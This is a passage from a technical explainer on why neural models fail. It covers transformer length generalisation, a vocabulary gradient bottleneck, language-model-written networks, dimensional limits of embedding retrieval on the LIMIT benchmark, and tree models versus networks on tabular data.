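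A program can check whether brackets balance by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It marks an error wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and accepts the string if there are no errors and the final counts are equal. It rejects ")(" because of the error at the first position, even though the final counts are equal.

No program of this kind computes parity. On strings that contain only ones, every count eventually grows linearly with the string's length, so every comparison between counts eventually stops changing. Beyond some length the program therefore always gives the same answer, but the correct answer changes with each added one.

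Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on tasks that a C-RASP program can solve. The learner chooses among transformers that can read up to $n$ symbols and are right on every input of up to $n/2$. It picks one with nearly the lowest complexity score, which counts layers, heads and numerical precision, and penalises large weights and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for large enough $n$ the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length $n$. This is because the score stays bounded as $n$ grows, which leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and each wrong one eventually fails on a training input.

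Real training does not minimise this score, but the predictions have held up well. In one set of experiments, all the tasks belonged to TC0, but according to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), success on longer inputs depended on whether C-RASP could express the task. Transformers can represent tasks that C-RASP cannot express, but only if their size or weights grow with the input, so training that favours simple solutions tends not to learn them. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework known.

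Whether a transformer generalises to longer strings can still depend on how its attention scores are scaled. C-RASP can express First, but standard transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on strings of length 10 were hardly better than chance at length 1,000. If the first position's attention score is 5 higher than every other position's, it gets 94 per cent of the attention among 10 positions but only 13 per cent among 1,000. When Chiang and Cholak multiplied all attention scores by $\log n$, the trained transformers were perfect at length 1,000. Huang and colleagues build this scaling into the transformers they analyse.

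A model may also fail on longer strings only because its training strings were too short. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate from the size of a C-RASP program how long the training strings must be, even for programs with two layers. For a smaller set of programs, which match transformers with fixed numerical precision, the paper gives a bound on that length that grows exponentially with program size.

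### A language of repeated symbols

Training can also fail on tasks that are much less sensitive than parity. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) introduces SpamLang, a language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. After the first symbol, a model only has to copy the previous one.

Language models represent each position with a list of $D$ numbers, which the output layer turns into a score for each of the $V$ symbols in the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi prove that $D=2$ is enough for SpamLang. If the symbols sit at different points on a circle, the model can give the current symbol the highest score by outputting a large multiple of its point. With 131,072 symbols, neighbouring points are so close that the multiple has to be in the billions. But the models in the experiment had $D=576$, which allows a much more practical solution. Each symbol gets a different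 code of 17 entries, each +1 or −1. To score a symbol, the model multiplies its code with the current symbol's code, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The right symbol scores 17 and every other symbol at most 15. Multiplying the scores by 5 gives the right symbol a probability above 99.9 per cent.

Training found no such solution for large vocabularies. Godey and Artzi trained transformers with 106 million weights (excluding those for the vocabulary) on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and for the largest vocabulary none of the learning rates they tried worked properly. The trained model kept switching to other symbols instead of repeating one.

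One proposed explanation is a gradient bottleneck. At each position, the loss gives a correction for all $V$ scores, raising the right one and lowering the others. The output layer compresses these corrections into $D$ numbers before they reach the earlier layers, and any part that cancels out in the compression is lost. If the scores are arranged in a table with a row for each context and a column for each symbol, a single update can therefore change the table in at most $2D$ independent directions. With $D=576$ and the largest vocabulary, that is 1,152 directions, while the ideal correction may need up to 131,072. In existing language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the compression removed 95 to 99 per cent of the corrections' magnitude.

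The experiment shows that the model class did not cause the failure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck. Godey and Artzi note that each symbol appears about 300 times even in the largest vocabulary. However, each sequence has 64 tokens, so each symbol appears in only about five sequences, compared with 625 in the smallest vocabulary. Some of the difficulty may come from having so few separate examples of each symbol. Keeping the number of sequences per symbol constant would separate this effect from that of the bottleneck.

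Godey and Artzi also trained eight models with about 2 billion weights on ordinary text, limiting the output layer to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The model with 4,096 dimensions matched the final loss of the one with 32 after training on a sixteenth as much text. Part of this gap may be approximation error, because a narrower output layer also restricts which combinations of probabilities the model can represent.

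### Networks that a language model writes

Constructing weights by hand used to take a specialist. In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a description of a task and writes a short program that sets every weight of a small network, without any training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 networks built this way as exact on every input in a stated domain. One of the 12, which calculates the day of the week, was off by one day on every date until a single constant was corrected. A thirteenth computes income tax to within $1.90, and the other two tasks have no exact answer.

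Some of these certificates come from trying every input, which is a proof only if rounding cannot change the result. Most of the written weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions, and the sums stay small enough for 32-bit arithmetic to compute them exactly. The network for Luhn, the checksum on payment cards, has $10^{16}$ possible inputs, too many to try, but its hidden layer can reach only 145 states, so checking those covers every input.

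Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained networks with the same architectures on examples, after tuning the learning rate, width and weight decay:

| Task | Written network | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Luhn checksum | 100% | 49–51% (chance: 50%) |
| Day of the week in centuries not seen in training | 100% | 7–15% (chance: 14%) |
| Roman numerals from 1,000, trained on 1–999 | 100% | 0% |
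| Distances in 30 × 30 mazes, trained on 10 × 10 | 100% | Below 0.2% |
| 8-bit addition, trained on 1% of the data | 100% | 42–55% |
| Is the king in check? | 100% | 89% |
| Is a completed Sudoku valid? | 100% | 100% |

The comparison is uneven because the language model received the rule, while gradient descent received only examples. Two theorems help explain why examples were not enough in some of these tasks.

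The first theorem concerns inputs that are never active in training. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so if that input is zero in every example, the data never changes the weight. The day-of-week network had separate inputs for the digits of the century, and the ones for earlier centuries were always zero because the training dates ran from 1900 to 2099. More dates from the same period would not have changed this.

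Giving the network the century as a single number, which is active in training, did not help either, and accuracy was below 3 per cent. The other part of the theorem suggests why. Two rules can agree on every training input but differ elsewhere, as with the missing corner in exclusive-or, and any prediction where they differ is wrong for at least one of them. For example, a learner cannot infer the tax rate on income above $500,000 from returns below that amount.

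The second theorem concerns checksums, which resemble parity. The Luhn algorithm doubles every other digit, adds the two digits of any result above 9, and accepts the number if the resulting digits sum to a multiple of 10. If one digit of a random 16-digit number is hidden, the chance that the number is valid is exactly one in ten, whatever the other 15 digits are. A network that has learned only part of the rule therefore predicts no better than one that has learned none of it.

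Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider a family of checksums that each double a different set of digits. If two of them treat 8 of the 16 digits differently, the covariance between their answers is about 0.0000001, compared with a variance of 0.09 for each. They prove that, for a large family of such checksums, the gradient is almost the same whichever checksum labelled the data, and the difference shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about which rule to learn. This doesn't strictly imply that training fails on Luhn, because the proof covers a family of checksums rather than one fixed target. The experiments are consistent with it, however, as the trained networks still did no better than chance after 10 million fresh numbers.

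### What working weights prove

If a set of weights is known to solve a task, the model class contains a solution, so approximation error cannot explain why a trained network fails on the same inputs. This holds only for the architecture, arithmetic and range of inputs that someone has checked. For example, the written shortest-path network is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong beyond it, and the maze network starts making mistakes after 684 steps if it runs in a common 16-bit format.

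Failing to find working weights, by training or by hand, does not prove that none exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first claimed that gradient descent could not learn the Sudoku rule. They withdrew the claim when better-tuned training, with 30,000 steps of fresh grids, reached 100 per cent in every run. Showing that the model class is the cause of a failure requires a mathematical proof, like Hahn's for hard attention.

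Theoretical reasons to expect training to fail can also be misleading. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a graph whose separate paths all start at a central point. The model is given the end of a path and must write out the whole path from the centre. Earlier models had failed at this even on small graphs when the prompt described the graph. In these experiments, models instead memorised the connections of one large graph in their weights. If they stored each connection separately, finding the first step would mean chaining many lookups, which should take exponentially long to learn. But the models succeeded on paths they had not seen in training, because their internal representations of the points reflected distances in the graph. This does not prove that the same architecture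 can solve the original version, where the graph changes with every prompt, though finding weights that solve that version would.

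## Did embedding size explain why search models failed a simple test?

Many search engines compare vectors instead of words. A neural network called an encoder turns each document into a vector with a fixed number of entries, called its embedding, and the engine stores these vectors in advance. When a query arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector with the same number of entries, and the engine returns the $k$ documents whose vectors have the highest dot product with it. Most models scale every vector to length 1, so these are also the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's.

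The number of entries in each vector, its dimension $d$, limits which documents a query can return together as its top results. In two dimensions, vectors of length 1 lie on a circle, and the two documents nearest to any query are always neighbours on that circle. If four documents lie in the order A, B, C, D, no query can return A and C as its top two results. The barrier is representational because moving the documents only changes which pairs no query can return.

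*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a general limit of this kind and uses it to explain why leading search models failed a simple test. The proof is correct, but later work shows that the models had more than enough dimensions for the test.

### How many dimensions does a search need?

Suppose there are $n$ documents, and every set of $k$ must be the top result for some query. Weller and colleagues also require a margin: each document in the set must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than each document outside it. Take two different sets, $A$ and $B$, with queries $u_A$ and $u_B$. Let $v_i$ be the vector of a document that is only in $A$, and $v_j$ the vector of one that is only in $B$. Then

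$$u_A\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 2\gamma, \qquad u_B\cdot(v_j-v_i)\ge 2\gamma.$$

Adding these gives $(u_A-u_B)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so $u_A$ and $u_B$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. If we draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around every query, the balls therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$ around the origin. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power $d$, so

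$$\binom{n}{k}\gamma^d\le(1+\gamma)^d, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

A million documents form about $5\times10^{11}$ pairs ($k=2$). The natural logarithm of that number is 26.9. With $\gamma=0.1$, we divide this by $\ln 11=2.40$ to get 11.2, so the search needs at least 12 dimensions. For sets of 1,000 documents instead of pairs, the bound rises to 3,296, close to the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings in research.

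The figures for large sets are less meaningful than they look. Wang, Yin and colleagues prove in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* that when $n$ is much larger than $k$, the gap in scores can't exceed about $1/\sqrt k$ in any number of dimensions. For $k=1{,}000$ this limit is about 0.03, so no embedding could achieve the gap of 0.2 on which the figure of 3,296 is based.

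Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the dimension needed to come close to the largest possible gap grows in proportion to $k\log(n/k)$. For pairs, going from a million documents to a billion raises the required dimension by only about half, which helps explain how models can search huge collections with short vectors.

### Fitting vectors directly to the answers

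Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. They removed the encoders and optimized the numbers in the document and query vectors directly, an approach they call free embeddings. They created one query for each pair of documents, trained the vectors on the correct answers, and kept adding documents until training could no longer get every query right. Twelve dimensions were enough for 46 documents, but 100 documents needed more than 18. A cubic curve fitted the results well. Extended far beyond the data, it suggests that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for about 4 million documents and 4,096 for about 250 million.

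They reasoned that if free vectors fail, no real search model can succeed. But in this case a solution exists that training did not find. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that five dimensions are enough to return every pair, however many documents there are. In a simplified version of their construction, document number $x$ gets the vector $(1,x,x^2,x^3,x^4)$. The query for documents $a$ and $b$ consists of the coefficients of the polynomial

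$$-\left((x-a)^2-\tfrac14\right)\left((x-b)^2-\tfrac14\right),$$

so each document's score is the value of this polynomial at its number. For $a=2$ and $b=5$, documents 1 to 6 score −11.8, 2.2, −2.8, −2.8, 2.2 and −11.8. Only the right two scores are positive, and scaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change that.

Such a solution is too fragile for practical use. For 50,000 documents in five dimensions, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin of only about $10^{-20}$, far smaller than the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. Still, it shows that the cubic curve does not describe what vectors can represent.

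Bangachev and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two losses. With InfoNCE, the loss that Weller and colleagues used, the required dimension again grew with the number of documents. With a sigmoid loss, which treats each pair of query and document as a separate yes-or-no question, it stayed close to 5. The original curve had therefore measured how well one loss function trains the vectors. One likely reason InfoNCE needed more dimensions is that its original version compares the combined score of the relevant documents with that of all documents. If one of two relevant documents scores very highly, this loss is already close to zero, even if the other scores badly.

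### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real search models. It contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes, such as apples or quokkas. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two profiles are relevant. To make the queries cover nearly every possible pair, they took all the relevant profiles from a core group of 46, which has 1,035 pairs.

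The embedding models did very poorly. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, recall@100, the share of relevant documents that appear among the top 100 results, was 19 per cent for Promptriever, 16 for GritLM and about 10 for Gemini Embeddings. BM25, a much older method that matches words, reached nearly 90 per cent. Even with only the 46 core profiles to search, the best embedding model put fewer than 60 per cent of the relevant profiles in its top two. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries together, answered every query correctly.

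Models with longer vectors did better, and shortening a model's vectors made it do worse. We'd expect both results if dimension were the limit, but shortening a vector also discards information that the model had learned to store in the removed part.

To check whether the models were unfamiliar with this kind of text, Weller and colleagues trained one on similar queries about other things people like. Its recall@10 rose from almost zero to 2.8 per cent at most. When they trained it on the test queries, it learned the task. They concluded that unfamiliar text was not the problem and that the task was intrinsically hard. But a model that can learn the test answers must have vectors long enough to represent them.

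We can write down vectors that solve LIMIT with a large margin in 47 dimensions. Each of the 46 core profiles gets its own axis, and all the other profiles share the 47th. A query halfway between two core axes scores 0.71 with the two right profiles and zero with the rest. This works only for pairs from the core group, but about 1,850 dimensions are enough for a general solution. Each likeable thing gets its own axis, and each profile's vector is the scaled sum of the axes for the things it lists. A profile with 48 likes then scores 0.14 if the person likes the thing in the query and zero otherwise. This solution works for any number of profiles, and several of the models that failed have 4,096 dimensions.

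Even 1,024 dimensions would work quite well. S and colleagues analyse a simple model in which each thing gets a random direction instead of its own axis. Irrelevant profiles then score around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, and relevant ones score around 0.14 with a similar spread. By a normal approximation, a relevant profile would rank in the top 100 of 50,000 about 96 per cent of the time. In the 1,024-dimensional Qwen3 model they tested, relevant profiles did so less than 3 per cent of the time.

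Weller and colleagues note that the 46-profile version fits in 12 dimensions, and that the models' failure on it suggests other weaknesses. With a gap of 0.2, their formula gives a minimum of only 3 dimensions.

### Does similar training help after all?

S and colleagues blame unfamiliar text, and a notion of relevance that doesn't match what the models learned in training. They report that further training raised the Qwen3 model's recall@10 on LIMIT from about 1 to about 40 per cent, which seems to contradict the earlier result. The details of their results explain much of the difference:

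| Extra training | Recall@2 | Recall@10 | Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 800 LIMIT queries, tested on the other 200 | 4.8% | 18.0% | 100% |
| 848 queries about other things, same profiles | 12.5% | 39.7% | 100% |
| The LIMIT queries with 50,000 new profiles | 18.8% | 38.9% | 73.9% |
| *Core group first, in random order* | *4.3%* | *21.7%* | *100%* |

The bottom row shows what a model would score if it had learned only which 46 profiles are ever relevant and ranked them at random. The model trained on 800 LIMIT queries scored about the same, so it may have learned nothing about what people like. The model trained on 848 other queries did better, but its perfect recall@50 suggests it also learned to put those 46 profiles first.

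The model trained on new profiles gives the clearest evidence of real learning, because its training data did not include LIMIT's core group, although it did include the queries. When S and colleagues replaced all the things people like with new ones, the model trained on LIMIT found none of the relevant profiles in its top 100. A model trained on queries about two things at once did better, with a recall@10 of 33 per cent. So these models can learn to search new profiles, but they do much worse with things that were not in their training queries. The training queries in the original experiment also included none of the things in the test queries, which makes its low score of 2.8 per cent less surprising.

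Training on LIMIT also made the model worse at ordinary search. Its recall@100 on MS MARCO, a collection of real web queries, fell from 63 to 38 per cent.

Multi-vector models had none of these problems. They store a separate vector for each token of a document, compare each query token with its best match in the document, and add up the results. After training on LIMIT, such a model correctly answered all the test queries and almost all the queries about new things, and it lost only about one percentage point on MS MARCO. It compares individual words by design, whereas an ordinary embedding model has to learn to fit 48 unrelated likes into one vector and find any of them there.

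### Good positions that the query encoder misses

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, ask whether the same thing happens on more realistic searches. They keep a model's document vectors fixed and look for the best possible vector for each query, using the correct answers. A query vector $x$ ranks a relevant document $p$ above an irrelevant document $m$ if $x\cdot(v_p-v_m)>0$. Finding a perfect query vector therefore means finding a plane through the origin with all these difference vectors on one side. A ranking support vector machine does this by minimising

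$$\tfrac12\|x\|^2+\alpha\sum_{p,m}\xi_{pm} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad x\cdot(v_p-v_m)\ge 1-\xi_{pm},\quad \xi_{pm}\ge0.$$

Each $\xi_{pm}$ measures how far one pair falls short of the required gap of 1, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. If every $\xi_{pm}$ is zero, the ranking is perfect. Otherwise, the recall of the resulting vector is still a lower bound on the best recall possible with these document vectors.

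They applied this to 20 datasets, including LIMIT, with document vectors from two models. Recall here is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the results when the search returns exactly as many documents as are relevant. For both models, the best query vectors reached at least 95 per cent recall on 17 of the 20 datasets. Trained query encoders did far worse on queries they had not seen, and passed 50 per cent on only three datasets.

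On LIMIT, the larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, had a recall of 1.000 on its training queries and 0.068 on unseen queries. Picking two profiles at random from the core group would give 0.043. A multi-vector model trained on the same queries scored 0.998 on the unseen ones, so the training queries contained enough information for a model with a suitable design.

These results rule out the arrangement of the document vectors as the main obstacle, but they don't show that the query encoder causes the failure. Suppose each document had a random vector with 2,560 entries. Such vectors are nearly at right angles, so the sum of any two would be an almost perfect query for that pair. The method would give a recall of about 100 per cent, but no encoder could work out the right vector for a new query, because the document vectors would contain no information about the documents. On LIMIT, the fixed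 vectors may likewise fail to record what each person likes in a form that an encoder can use.

Too few training examples are another likely cause of failure on some datasets. Twelve of the 20 datasets come from BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult questions, and had only 53 to 135 training queries each. On these 12, the larger model's average recall was 0.98 on training queries and 0.25 on new ones, which is typical of estimation error. Wikum and colleagues also note that their training method may be part of the cause and that better encoders may exist.

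### A search that is easy to represent and hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good query encoder can exist but be extremely hard to learn. In their construction, a query is a list of $P$ bits that record which keywords it contains. A hidden rule turns the query into a short code. Each bit of the code is the parity of certain keywords, meaning whether the query contains an odd or even number of them. There is one document for every possible code, and a document is relevant if its code differs from the query's in at most a fixed number of bits.

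If every vector lists the bits of a code as +1 or −1, each differing bit lowers the score by 2, so the ranking is perfect. A small network with one hidden layer can compute the query's vector from its keywords. But the theorem shows that any learning method that uses only averages over the training data, each with a small error, needs exponentially many averages to do noticeably better than chance. The theorem also covers gradient descent on small batches under certain conditions.

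The proof uses a family of possible rules, any two of which give a random query the same code no more often than chance. Each average can therefore rule out only a small fraction of the rules. With 300 keywords, 1,024 documents and an error of 0.01 in each average, there are about $10^{27}$ rules, and one average rules out at most about ten million. A method that succeeds half the time would need more than $10^{19}$ averages.

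A method that solves linear equations could learn the same task easily. Each training example gives a set of these equations for the hidden rule, and 600 examples are almost certainly enough to find the rule exactly. The difficulty therefore comes from learning by averages, as it did with the checksums that gradient descent could not learn. The theorem doesn't explain LIMIT either, because finding a word in a list involves no parity.

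### When is dimension really to blame?

As LIMIT shows, a lower bound explains a failure only when the model has fewer dimensions than the bound requires for that task. Above the bound, the theorem makes no prediction, and the model may fail for other reasons. Repeatedly finding only one of several relevant documents is therefore not enough to show that a system has hit the geometric limits, though VentureBeat quoted advice calling this "a clear indication" of them.

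In *The Voronoi Bottleneck*, a study of product search at Walmart, Balne, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) attribute 40 per cent of 500 failed searches to a lack of capacity. Yet they calculate that the task needs at least about 50 dimensions, and their model has 768. They argue that imperfect training makes a model run short of capacity even when it has many more dimensions than the minimum, but that would be an optimisation error. Their remedy, a different training loss, raised recall@100 from 83.0 to 84.9 per cent without adding dimensions.

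Improvement with longer vectors is also weak evidence that embedding size caused the failure. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) found that longer vectors improve search on tasks similar to the training task, with diminishing returns. They tested vectors up to 16 times as long as the encoder's internal vectors. But they produced the longer vectors with a single linear layer, so vectors just one entry longer than the internal ones could give exactly the same scores. Beyond that length the model can't represent any new rankings, so any further gain must come from easier training.

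For some searches, though, a single vector is too small. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs queries and documents for which single vectors need exponential size to rank every relevant document above the others, while multi-vector embeddings need only polynomial size. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, single-vector models did poorly and hardly improved with training, while multi-vector models improved a lot. These scores alone can't confirm that vector size was the cause, because models showed much the same pattern on LIMIT, where dimension was not the cause. The proof can confirm it if the benchmark is large enough to require more dimensions than the models have.

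## What separates tree models from neural networks on tables of data?

Much of the data in business, medicine and science comes as tables, with a row for each loan, patient or house and a column for each measurement. For many years, models built from decision trees made better predictions from such data than neural networks, even though networks had overtaken other models on images and text. The evidence points to a cause other than networks being unable to represent the patterns in tables.

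### How trees make predictions

A decision tree splits rows into groups using a series of thresholds, each on a single column. A tree for house prices might first separate houses larger than 100 square metres from smaller ones, then split each group by age. Rows that take the same branch at every split end up in the same leaf, and the tree predicts the average training label in that leaf. Training adds one split at a time, choosing the column and threshold that reduce the training error most. The resulting function is constant within each of a set of boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes.

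Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each trained on the errors that the previous ones left. Suppose the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model starts from the average, 2.5. A tree that splits between 2 and 3 corrects this by −1 on the left and +1 on the right, so the predictions become 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. A second tree splits between 1 and 2 and changes them to 1, 1.67, 3.67 and 3.67. The sum has more steps than either tree, but it is still flat between them. LightGBM, one of the models in the solubility benchmark, works this way, as do XGBoost and CatBoost, though all three usually shrink each correction. A random forest averages many trees instead, which also gives a piecewise-constant function.

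Trees with enough boxes can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. They can also represent some jumps exactly, since a single split computes the unit step.

A boosted model whose trees each have only one split cannot represent exclusive-or, no matter how many trees it has. On two columns, such a model computes $g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$. For exclusive-or, $g_1(1)+g_2(-1)$ and $g_1(-1)+g_2(1)$ must be positive, while $g_1(1)+g_2(1)$ and $g_1(-1)+g_2(-1)$ must be negative. This is impossible because both pairs have the same total. One tree with three splits can represent exclusive-or, but training may have trouble finding it because splitting on either column alone doesn't reduce the error.

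### Three changes to the data

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree-based models with four neural networks on 45 datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows from each. They tried about 400 settings for each model on each dataset. The tree models did better no matter how much the networks were tuned.

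To find out why, they changed the data and measured how the gap responded:

| Change | Tree models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth the training labels | Accuracy fell markedly | Accuracy hardly changed |
| Rotate the columns at random | Fell behind the networks | The Resnet, a simple network, was unaffected |
| Remove uninformative columns | Lost some of their lead | The Resnet came closer to the trees |
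| Add columns of random numbers | Suffered less | The Resnet fell further behind |

Smoothing replaced each training label with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows, which erased abrupt changes. Evidently the trees had been using those changes and the networks hadn't. On an electricity-price dataset, for example, a random forest with default settings was right 85 per cent of the time and a network 80 per cent. The forest followed sharp changes between dates that the network missed.

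Rotation replaces each column with a mix of the original columns. With two columns, age and income, the new ones might be 0.8 × age + 0.6 × income and 0.8 × income − 0.6 × age. The rotation loses no information because it can be undone. If the first layer of a network computes $Wx$ and the rotation turns $x$ into $Rx$, the weights $WR^\top$ give the same result as before, so the network's model class is unchanged. A tree, however, can split only one column at a time, and a simple threshold on age becomes a diagonal boundary in the new columns.

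This also helps explain the effect of uninformative columns, which are common in real tables. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that a boosted tree model lost little accuracy when they removed up to half of the columns. A learner that treats all rotations alike can't benefit from the useless information being in separate columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2004 theorem by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, the number of examples such a learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

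These results don't show that networks cannot represent the right function. A network can ignore a column by giving it a weight of zero, and it can approximate an abrupt change with a steep slope. Trees and networks differ in inductive bias, meaning which of the many functions that fit the data a training method tends to choose. Grinsztajn and colleagues call it "hard, albeit not impossible" to find settings with which networks learn the irregular patterns. On the larger datasets, raising the number of training rows from 10,000 to 50,000 narrowed the gap between trees and networks in most cases, as we would expect if much of it was estimation error. Some of it may have been optimisation error, which we can't distinguish from estimation error using test accuracy alone.

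### A line that keeps rising

Trees have their own weakness, which is easiest to see outside the range of the training data. Suppose the true relationship is $y=3x$ and the training rows have no noise and evenly spaced values of $x$ from 0 to 10. With more rows, the tree can have more leaves, which we'll assume are equally wide.

| Leaves | Largest error from 0 to 10 | Prediction at $x=20$ | Error at $x=20$ |
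|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 29.85 | 30.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 29.985 | 30.015 |

The correct output for an input of 20 is 60, but the tree gives every input above 10 the prediction from its last leaf. As more data is added, the tree's error shrinks towards zero within the range of the data but settles at 30 for an input of 20. A straight line fitted to any two of the rows would be exactly right.

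The tree's error at 20 comes from the limited range of the data. With rows up to 20, the same kind of tree could add splits there and predict well. The rows from 0 to 10 also fit a quantity that stops rising at 30, such as a capped fee. In that case, the tree would be right and the straight line wrong. The line succeeds here only because its model class contains no function that levels off.

If the inputs have no upper limit, the model class also causes the failure. Every finite tree is constant beyond its outermost split, so its error on a line that rises forever grows without limit, whatever data it was trained on. Boosting doesn't help, because a sum of constants is a constant. Two remedies are to fit a straight line first and train the trees on the residuals, or to put a linear formula in each leaf. A network with $\max(0,\cdot)$ units continues in a straight line beyond its last bend,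 although training may give that line the wrong slope.

Diagonal boundaries are difficult for trees even within the range of the data. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the task is to predict whether $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$. A tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. A staircase with $n$ equal steps needs $2n$ leaves and misclassifies $1/(4n)$ of the inputs. Reducing the error to 1 per cent therefore takes 50 leaves, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes 500, and each leaf needs training rows near the boundary. A linear classifier represents the boundary exactly with two weights. A tree can also represent it exactly, with a single split, if someone adds a column for $x_1-x_2$.

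### How networks caught up

By 2025, ordinary networks had caught up with boosted trees. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053. CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, came first when each model used only its single best setting, but the best networks matched or beat the boosted trees when predictions were averaged over several tuned versions of each model.

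Larger datasets can't be the whole explanation. Fifteen of the 51 datasets have between 10,000 and 100,000 training rows, more than the 2022 comparison allowed, but the network RealMLP also does better on average than the boosted trees on the 36 smaller ones, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). An average of several networks is itself a wider network, so averaging did not require a fundamentally different model class. Averaging was not the only improvement, since the leading networks, TabM and RealMLP, also had newer designs than those in the 2022 comparison.

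The larger change came from tabular foundation models, which are trained on many other tables before being used on a new one. The best known is TabPFN. According to *MultiModalPFN* (2026), each of TabPFN's training examples is a whole synthetic table, in which a transformer predicts the labels of some rows from the other, labelled rows. The user gives TabPFN the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table together, and it predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its weights.

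The first version could handle 1,000 rows, and the current one, TabPFN-3.5 from the company Prior Labs, can handle a million. These are its results on the TabArena datasets, where "tuned" models also average several versions:

| Model | Elo rating | Fitting time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, default settings | 1,866 | 1.8 seconds |
| RealMLP, tuned | 1,474 | 2,951 seconds |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,404 | 417 seconds |
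| CatBoost, tuned | 1,394 | 1,346 seconds |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,352 | 693 seconds |

In the Elo system, a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91 per cent. By that formula, TabPFN-3.5 should beat the tuned RealMLP about 90 per cent of the time, while RealMLP should beat LightGBM only about 60 per cent of the time.

More data did help neural networks, but it came from pre-training on artificial tables, not from extra rows in the user's own table. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Google's TabFM trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. These datasets in effect supply an inductive bias. For example, the ones used to train another model, Mitra, include tables generated with decision trees, which should teach a network to expect the sharp boundaries that trees favour.

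New input encodings address the weaknesses that Grinsztajn and colleagues had found. Prior Labs describes two additions in TabPFN-3.5:

- The model multiplies each value by several learned frequencies and takes the sine and cosine. With a frequency of 100, the values 0 and 0.01 become 0 and 1, whose sines are 0 and 0.84, so a tiny difference in the input becomes a large one.
- The model also receives each value's rank among the training rows in its column. A column of incomes and a column of their logarithms have the same ranks, so a few huge incomes no longer squash the rest together. Above the highest training value the rank stays at its maximum, but the model still gets the value itself and can tell 11 from 20.

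Both encodings treat each column separately, so the model no longer treats all rotations alike.

The model class has changed too, since TabPFN takes the whole training table as input and version 3.5 is twice as wide as version 3. But the success of tuned ordinary networks suggests that the older class already contained good solutions. The gap seems to have closed mainly because synthetic data, encodings and tuning now help networks learn better functions. It is unclear how much each contributed, because Prior Labs changed the encodings, width and synthetic tables together between versions 3 and 3.5, when TabPFN's rating rose from 1,631 to 1,866.

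Foundation models don't perform best on every kind of table. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested an earlier generation of them on 142 datasets, including some where the test rows came from a later period or from a group absent from training, such as a new hospital. The foundation models were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but trees and conventional networks did better on larger tables and on new groups. TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps. On the same benchmark, tuned conventional networks still do better on new groups, later periods and large tables overall, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on new groups and later periods when the tables have at most 100,000 rows.

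### Rules between columns

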